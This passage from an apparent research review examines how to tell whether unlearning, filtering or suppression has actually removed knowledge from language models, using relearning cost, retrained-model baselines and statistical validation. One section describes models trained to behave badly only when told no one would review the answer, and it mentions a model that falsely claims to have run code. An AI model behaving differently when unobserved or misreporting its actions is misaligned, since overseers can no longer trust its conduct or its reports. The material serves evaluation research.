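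The conclusion also depended on the scoring method. Fine-tuning tended to restore accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the model on the letter it preferred, but not when they scored the text of each answer, especially after NPO. They found the same split with a prompt that a search algorithm had optimised to recover forgotten biology. With this prompt, the unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time, but only 26.3% of its written answers were right.

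Such a prompt might itself contain information. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough room for the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions (about 1,430 bits). But the researchers who made the original prompt optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how the answers to all the others could have got into it.

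Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, then optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prompt to the version that hadn't memorised the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt might instead have helped the model choose answer letters or use biology it already knew. Either way, a higher score after prompting is poor evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind.

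The objection is weaker when the fine-tuning data is tiny and the recovery is large. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which RMU reduced a model's score to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forget domain raised it to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five unrelated examples could teach a model how to answer, but they could hardly teach it enough biology to explain that recovery.

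### Comparing with a population of retrained models

Where retraining is feasible, one never-learned model may not be enough for comparison, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes and used the variation among them as the standard for unlearned models. Training all ten took about one hour on a single A100 processor.

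The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two networks arrange the same images in their internal activations. For images of the forgotten class, the retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, with a reference interval of 0.78 to 0.84. An auditor with only one retrained model might have mistaken the gap between 0.80 and 1 for incomplete forgetting, although it is ordinary variation between training runs.

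Yong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten models to see how often a given unlearned model fell outside the interval. They counted a difference as detected if this happened at least 95% of the time, undetected if it happened at most 5% of the time, and inconclusive otherwise. They applied six such measures. A further retrained model, held back as a check, passed five and was inconclusive on the sixth. Six unlearning methods failed all six measures, and a seventh failed four and was inconclusive on two.

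The table compares four of those methods with the retrained models. Classifier accuracy is how often a simple classifier trained on each network's activations recognised images of the forgotten class. The last column shows how many epochs of fine-tuning on five forgotten images each model needed to recognise at least 90% of new ones.

| Model | Similarity to retrained models | Classifier accuracy | Epochs to relearn the class |
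|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

The SSD and POUR-D models look suppressed by every measure in the table. The simple classifier detected the forgotten class more easily in these models than in the retrained ones, and these models also relearned it sooner.

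The other two show why relying on relearning speed alone is risky. SCRUB relearned fastest, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell to zero, so it was probably giving almost every image the forgotten label. Amnesiac never relearned the class within the limit, yet the simple classifier recognised the class better from Amnesiac's activations than from those of any other model in the table.

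A model can also fall outside the interval without having kept information. The UNSIR method had a similarity of only 0.02, but it had damaged the network so badly that accuracy on the retained classes was 28%. An auditor can use the comparison to detect that an unlearned model differs from models that never saw the data, but needs another test to find out why. Yong and colleagues point out that passing doesn't prove removal either.

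Pretraining ten language models takes far more compute than retraining ten image classifiers. Yong and colleagues suggest that when the data to be forgotten was added during fine-tuning, researchers could start from the released base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving that data out. Yoon and colleagues built a single never-learned model this way. This approach doesn't help with knowledge from pretraining, the kind for which Deeb and Roger found unlearning least effective.

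### Estimating what remains

Without a matched never-learned model, an auditor can still put a rough minimum on how many facts an unlearned model has kept. Suppose it gets 40% of 157 held-out questions right after fine-tuning, each with four options. If it knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Setting this to 0.40 gives $k=0.2$, so the model could recall about a fifth of the facts. Allowing for chance in a test of this size, the share is roughly between 10% and 30%.

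That estimate assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. If fine-tuning could raise such a model's score to 31.2%, as with the invented birthdays, the estimate would fall to about 13%. The auditor can measure this baseline by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that can't know the facts. For recent events, the auditor can use a model whose training data ended before they happened. This model doesn't have to match the audited model as closely as a control for relearning speed must, because it is used only to measure how well the answers can be guessed. A suitable model may be hard to find for older facts that appear in most models' training data.

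The result is a minimum because another split, format or method might recover more. If the score stays at the floor, the auditor can report that these attempts failed, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed when the attempts are more varied. The estimate also doesn't measure how much easier it would be to restore the knowledge than to teach it to a model that never had it. Measuring that difference still requires a never-learned model with similar architecture and training.

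Skills are harder to audit than facts. Deeb and Roger note that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because the parts of such a capability are not independent. Training on some programming problems would help a model solve others, whether or not it could program before, so good results on held-out problems could come from either elicitation or teaching.

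## Whether the known cases can validate an elicitation diagnostic

Auditors can't use unguessable facts to test for a skill such as programming, so they need an elicitation diagnostic that has already worked on models with known training histories. Success on those models validates the diagnostic only if three claims hold: researchers know what each model trained on, the training history determines what the weights contain, and a diagnostic that sorts these models correctly will also correctly sort models that weren't built for testing. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

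### What researchers know about the training data

Researchers who build a calibration case choose its data and can keep a copy of everything the model trained on. If someone doubts the label, they can search that data or retrain the model. Invented facts, such as Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, leave almost no doubt about the label.

With web text, researchers know which filter they ran but can't read everything that passed it. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to remove medical documents from the training data and to pick out medical documents for one of the tests that checked the filtering. They warn that the filter and the test may share blind spots. If the classifier overlooked veterinary medicine, for example, the model would learn some of it and the test would contain none. Their other tests used PubMed papers and medical exams from elsewhere, which helps, but these don't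 cover all of medicine.

So "never-learned" usually means that the model saw very little of the domain. That is good enough for many purposes if researchers estimate how much it saw.

### Whether the history determines what the weights contain

The argument that a model can't know arbitrary facts it was never trained on is close to a proof. A model's weights depend only on its training data and on random choices made during training, so they contain no information about facts that are independent of both. For example, a model can't know a birthday that someone generated at random after training ended.

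Few capabilities that evaluators care about are arbitrary in this way. Models can work out some medicine from biology, or learn how to write stories about deadlines from other stories. Removing the relevant documents makes such capabilities less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Chance also affects what a model learns from the data it does see. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models could fall into two groups, one that had acquired a capability and one that hadn't, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It links a capability's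 sudden appearance to the moment when the network learns which earlier tokens to attend to for that task.

Suppose 70% of training runs on the full data produce a certain skill. If a researcher trains one unfiltered model and then tries to suppress the skill, there is a 30% chance that the model never had it and so can't serve as a positive control. Testing the model before suppression catches this mistake, but it can't show how much of the skill is left afterwards.

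Researchers can be most confident that a model lacks a capability when the capability is knowledge of arbitrary facts, and most confident that a model has one when they can still demonstrate it after hiding it, as they can with a password-locked model. Most comparisons with never-learned models use models trained to unlearn biology or medicine, which meet neither condition.

### Diagnostics that have met known cases

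*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, measures how few parameters fine-tuning has to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered.

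One hundred parameters can't hold much new knowledge. At 32 bits each, they can store at most 3,200 bits, and Donoway and colleagues point out that training rarely gets near this kind of limit. At one bit each, 100 parameters could store the answers to 50 four-option questions. If training them improved a model's answers to thousands of varied medical questions, most of the medical knowledge must already have been in the other weights.

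But some of the recovery could come from learning the answer format, and testing a model that never learned the capability would show how much. The paper's abstract doesn't mention never-learned or suppressed capabilities, and it calls the method only "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

*Bits That Count* (2026) comes closer to validating a diagnostic. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked patterns in excess description length (EDL) to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

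This appears to be the companion paper that Donoway and colleagues announced alongside their theory of EDL. The experiments they previewed include one clear intervention. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured EDL on a task that needed it. The lesson reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Because the researchers controlled the lesson, this is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned.

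The preview lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model called TinyStories-1B. If TinyStories-1B was trained only on children's stories, as its name suggests, it would be close to a model that never learned arithmetic. But the preview lists no model in which the researchers had suppressed a capability through unlearning, locking or refusal training. The experiments compared models that had learned a skill with models that hadn't, so they don't show whether EDL can detect a suppressed skill, which an evaluator facing a low score needs to know. EDL might detect multiplication that a model was recently taught and still miss biology knowledge that RMU has disrupted.

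Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested models with hidden behaviours against matched controls. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. One version left out obvious risks, for example, and another agreed with faulty reasoning. They trained the five controls on the same prompts to always behave well. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups.

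They then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but updated only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn in general, they also calculated

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

With $p=5\%$, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control in all five pairs. When too few weights were trained, neither model learned anything, and when too many were trained, the control learned just as fast. Using training examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour, the method also distinguished the ordinary Qwen3-14B from seven models that another team had built.

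These are the best-matched controls used to test any of the three diagnostics, but they aren't never-learned models. Every control could leave out a risk or agree with a bad argument if trained or asked to, so the experiment tested for a tendency, not a capability. Kane and colleagues say they didn't establish false-positive or false-negative rates.

Two further experiments used ordinary released models, with labels based on behaviour instead of training history. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users in anger. At $p=5\%$, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the angry outbursts. This match with the search is encouraging, but failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists, so if the new method's results had conflicted with the search's, nobody could have said which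 were wrong.

### Whether success carries over to other models

The best reason to expect a diagnostic to generalise is that it measures something connected to the cause. If suppression leaves knowledge in the weights, restoring it should take little new information, whether the subject is Korean or virology. The same should hold for untested suppression methods. Kane and colleagues' results offer some support, since their method also worked on models built by other people.

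But the best share of weights to train varied from case to case. For most of the five behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained 3% to 10% of the weights, but for leaving tasks unfinished it was widest at 10% to 50%. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after long conversations, and they had to train 15% to 25% of the weights to separate it from models that don't. They found these ranges by trying many values on models whose labels they knew. An auditor with an unknown model would have to choose a value without such labels, or try several and decide what to do when the results conflict.

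The kind of capability also matters. O'Brien and colleagues, whose biology filter greatly slowed relearning, also examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Those models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A diagnostic that worked well on biology could therefore misclassify a newly taught tendency as a hidden one.

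### A cut-off that fails in the next study

An evaluator might conclude that a model had a hidden capability if it matches the unfiltered baseline after fewer than 40 million tokens of fine-tuning, and that it had to learn the capability if it needs more. This rule correctly classifies the biology models built by Shilov and colleagues, whose RMU model needed 13 million tokens and whose filtered models needed at least 85 million.

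Glarou and Jaggi's study of medicine is a counterexample to the rule. They trained models of four sizes in four ways, and all sixteen relearned within 2.09 million tokens. The rule would classify all of them as having hidden medical knowledge, although the developers had filtered medical documents or tokens out of every model's ordinary training data. The table shows the biology models and the largest medical models, along with a second rule that returns "elicitation" only if savings relative to a document-filtered control exceed 0.5.

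| Model | Domain in ordinary pretraining? | Millions of tokens to relearn | Result with 40-million cut-off | Savings | Result with savings cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | Yes | 13 | Elicitation | 0.85 | Elicitation |
| Biology, weak filter | No | 85 | Teaching | 0 | Used as control |
| Biology, strict filter | No | 92 | Teaching | −0.08 | Teaching |
| Medicine, document filter | No | 0.10 | Elicitation | 0 | Used as control |
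| Medicine, token filter | No | 0.23 | Elicitation | −1.2 | Teaching |
| Medicine, document filter then RMU | No | 0.15 | Elicitation | −0.5 | Teaching |
| Medicine, DETER | No | 2.09 | Elicitation | −19 | Teaching |

The first rule still fails after adjusting for the length of pretraining. For the biology models, 40 million tokens is about 1.1% of the training data. The slowest medical model needed about 0.01% of its own, largely because matching the baseline on PubMed papers mostly meant learning how such papers are written.

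Comparing each model with a control from the same study removes this problem, and the savings rule then gets every case in the table right. But it would miss knowledge that two other models still had. Rathi and Radford's RMU model had savings of only 0.33 against their document-filtered control, and so did Jain and colleagues' counting network that had learned a shortcut.

The result also depends on which never-learned model the evaluator picks as the control. If it is the token-filtered medical model, the document-filtered one has savings of about 0.54 and the rule returns "elicitation". That might be correct, since the document filter let some medical passages through. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 wouldn't resolve the problem, because the missed cases have savings of 0.33.

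### A design that separates knowledge from damage

A better test would train models both with and without the domain, and then apply the same suppression method to a copy of each.

| | No suppression | Suppression applied |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in pretraining | Unfiltered baseline | Learned-then-suppressed model |
| Domain removed from pretraining | Never-learned model | Never-learned model with the same suppression |

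Most studies compare the learned-then-suppressed model with the plain never-learned one. That comparison changes two things at once, because only one of the models has been through suppression. Write $T$ for relearning cost, with P or A for a domain present in or absent from pretraining, and S or N for suppression or none. Then

$$\frac{T_{AN}}{T_{PS}}=\frac{T_{AS}}{T_{PS}}\times\frac{T_{AN}}{T_{AS}}.$$

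The left side is the usual ratio. The first factor on the right compares two models that had the same suppression but differ in what they learned. The second factor shows what suppression does to a model with little or nothing to suppress.

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model took 1.47 times as long to relearn after RMU. In Rathi and Radford's study, the document-filtered model took 1.5 times as long to relearn as the RMU model. If RMU had slowed relearning by the same factor in that study, the ratio due to knowledge would have been about 2.2 instead of 1.5. This adjustment is rough because the two studies used different models and RMU settings, but it's large enough to matter.

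The three low-scoring models should also start with equal scores, and preferably equal losses, or one might finish first because it started ahead. Researchers could tune the strength of suppression separately for each model, but then the two suppressed models would have been treated differently. To avoid this, they could use Lee and colleagues' approach and train all three models to copy the outputs of one never-learned model, so that each gets the same extra training and ends up behaving almost identically.

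Each cell needs several pretraining runs. Glarou and Jaggi repeated their fine-tuning with three seeds but pretrained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much relearning speed varies between models with the same history. If a capability appears in some runs and not in others, an experiment with one model per cell can give a clear but misleading result.

Researchers should choose the cut-off, training settings and number of fine-tuning steps on some domains, record them, and then test them on a domain they haven't used. Ideally, the person running the diagnostic wouldn't know which model was which. Kane and colleagues took a step in this direction by preregistering how they would select the seven models from another team. But they selected the models that showed their hidden behaviour most clearly, which probably made the method look better than it would on a random selection.

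Pretraining is the main expense, but each model can serve several domains. With five domains and three seeds, training one model with and one without each domain would take 30 runs. A model trained without Korean can also be the "present" case for chess, medicine, law and music. Five models that each lack a different one of these domains would give every domain one model that never learned it and four that did. With three seeds each, that would take only 15 runs. The domains have to be fairly unrelated, so biology and medicine would be a bad pair.

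### How far the Deep Ignorance models fill the grid

The eighteen models O'Brien and colleagues published come closest to this design. Eleven of them fit directly into the grid if circuit breaking and circuit breaking with extra adversarial training count as two versions of suppression.

| | No suppression | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 model | 1 model | 1 model |
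| Filtered | 4 models | 2 models | 2 models |

Of the other seven, four are checkpoints from before the final stage of pretraining, two were trained on false biology, and one had a much looser filter. All eighteen have the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. An evaluator could try a diagnostic on all four kinds of model without paying for any pretraining.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text has separated the circuit-broken models from the filtered ones. An evaluator could turn this into a diagnostic rule, but would have to test it on another subject before relying on it.

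The grid has one model per recipe, so it can't show how much the results depend on the seed. The four filtered models aren't independent cases, because their filters share a list of terms. The suite also covers only one domain and one family of suppression methods, and it includes no model trained to refuse or locked with a password.

The unfiltered baseline also knew little of the tested material. It scored only 36.3% when O'Brien and colleagues presented each answer separately. Corrected for guessing, this means the "present" models had learned about 15% of the material before suppression. A diagnostic could miss this little knowledge and still work on a model that knew the subject well. It could also pass by detecting side effects of circuit breaking. The filtered models that also had circuit breaking are important for checking this, because if the diagnostic returned "elicitation" for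 them too, it would be detecting the suppression method rather than the knowledge.

### How many cases a perfect record needs

Five correct results out of five sounds impressive. But if a diagnostic has a true error rate of $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

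$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=5$ this is 0.45, so Kane and colleagues' perfect record on their five pairs is compatible with a method that gets the order wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The true rate is probably well below these limits, especially when the two groups are far apart. Still, ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 cases without an error. An evaluator also needs separate rates for missed capabilities and false alarms, which requires 59 suppressed models and 59 never-learned ones. No published set of language models is close to that size.

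The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the models on which someone will use the diagnostic. Running one recipe with ten seeds gives ten measurements of that recipe, but the diagnostic has still been tested on only one recipe. The 40-million-token rule made no errors on Shilov and colleagues' three models, then was wrong about every model in Glarou and Jaggi's study. Training the biology models with a hundred more seeds wouldn't have revealed this problem.

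Small models are the only affordable way to get dozens of independent cases. Researchers could train many of them, each missing a different language, game or invented body of facts, and use them to estimate the diagnostic's error rates. They could then test a handful of large models to check whether those rates still apply at a realistic scale. With so few large models, they could detect a big change in the error rates but would probably miss a modest one.

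### False alarms and base rates

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that elicitation by training can improve models with no hidden capability. Studies that use only models with a hidden capability, such as the comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, can't measure how often such improvements cause a false alarm.

A test's false-alarm rate matters more when hidden capabilities are rare. In the earlier example, a test flagged 90% of suppressed models and 5% of never-learned ones, and about 95% of its alarms were correct, but only because the two kinds of model were equally common. Suppose an evaluator instead runs the test on 100 low-scoring models, of which only five have a hidden capability. On average, it would correctly flag 4.5 of those five and wrongly flag 4.75 of the other 95, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were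 45%, which five perfect results can't rule out, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

The opposite situation may be more common. Nearly every large model trained on ordinary web text has learned a lot of medicine, so if one scores at chance on a medical exam, somebody has probably suppressed that knowledge. Suppose 95 of the 100 low-scoring models have a hidden capability. The diagnostic would miss 9.5 of them and correctly return "teaching" for 4.75 of the other 5, so two thirds of its reassuring "teaching" results would be wrong.

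Developers have a reason to want evidence that a model lacks a harmful capability, because they could use it in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues note that several groups have argued that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the capability. If the developer filtered the pretraining data and can document it, the base rate of hidden capabilities is low and this result adds useful support. Without such a record, the tampering could easily have missed a hidden capability.

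An evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of the base rate, which varies by subject, before running the diagnostic. General medicine is widely covered on the web, but a specialised laboratory method might appear in a few dozen papers, which makes it much harder to guess whether a given model has learned it.

### Domains that a model has partly learned

All of these calculations assume that each model either has a capability or lacks it, but many real models will have learned part of a subject. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' loosest filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the strictest. The resulting model was probably trained without the most obviously hazardous texts but with many borderline ones, so neither "never-learned" nor "learned" describes it well.

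A single cut-off can misclassify such a model even when the measurement is accurate. In the earlier toy example of 100 separate facts, a never-learned model absorbs 100 nats of EDL in learning them all. Suppose another model has learned 40 of the facts and had them suppressed, and that one example is enough to bring all 40 back. This model absorbs about 60 nats for the remaining facts and a few more to undo the suppression. Its EDL is around 60% of the never-learned model's, so a rule that requires a reduction of at least half would return "teaching", even though the 40 suppressed facts might include the only ones an attacker wanted.

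It would help if evaluators measured relearning separately for each topic, or for each step of a procedure, instead of averaging over a whole exam. This needs more test questions and controls, and small groups of questions give noisier results.

Calibration cases can also include models trained on only some of a domain's text. Shilov and colleagues varied how much of the Spanish in their bilingual stories went unlabelled, and found that a filtered model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a small share. Researchers could build a similar series to test a diagnostic, training models on 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the domain's documents and applying the same suppression to a copy of each. The amount of domain text gives this series an independent scale, which UNDO's levels of damage lack. A useful diagnostic should show stronger signs of hidden knowledge each time the share rises,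 though not necessarily by equal amounts, because the first 1% of the documents may teach a model far more than the last 1%.
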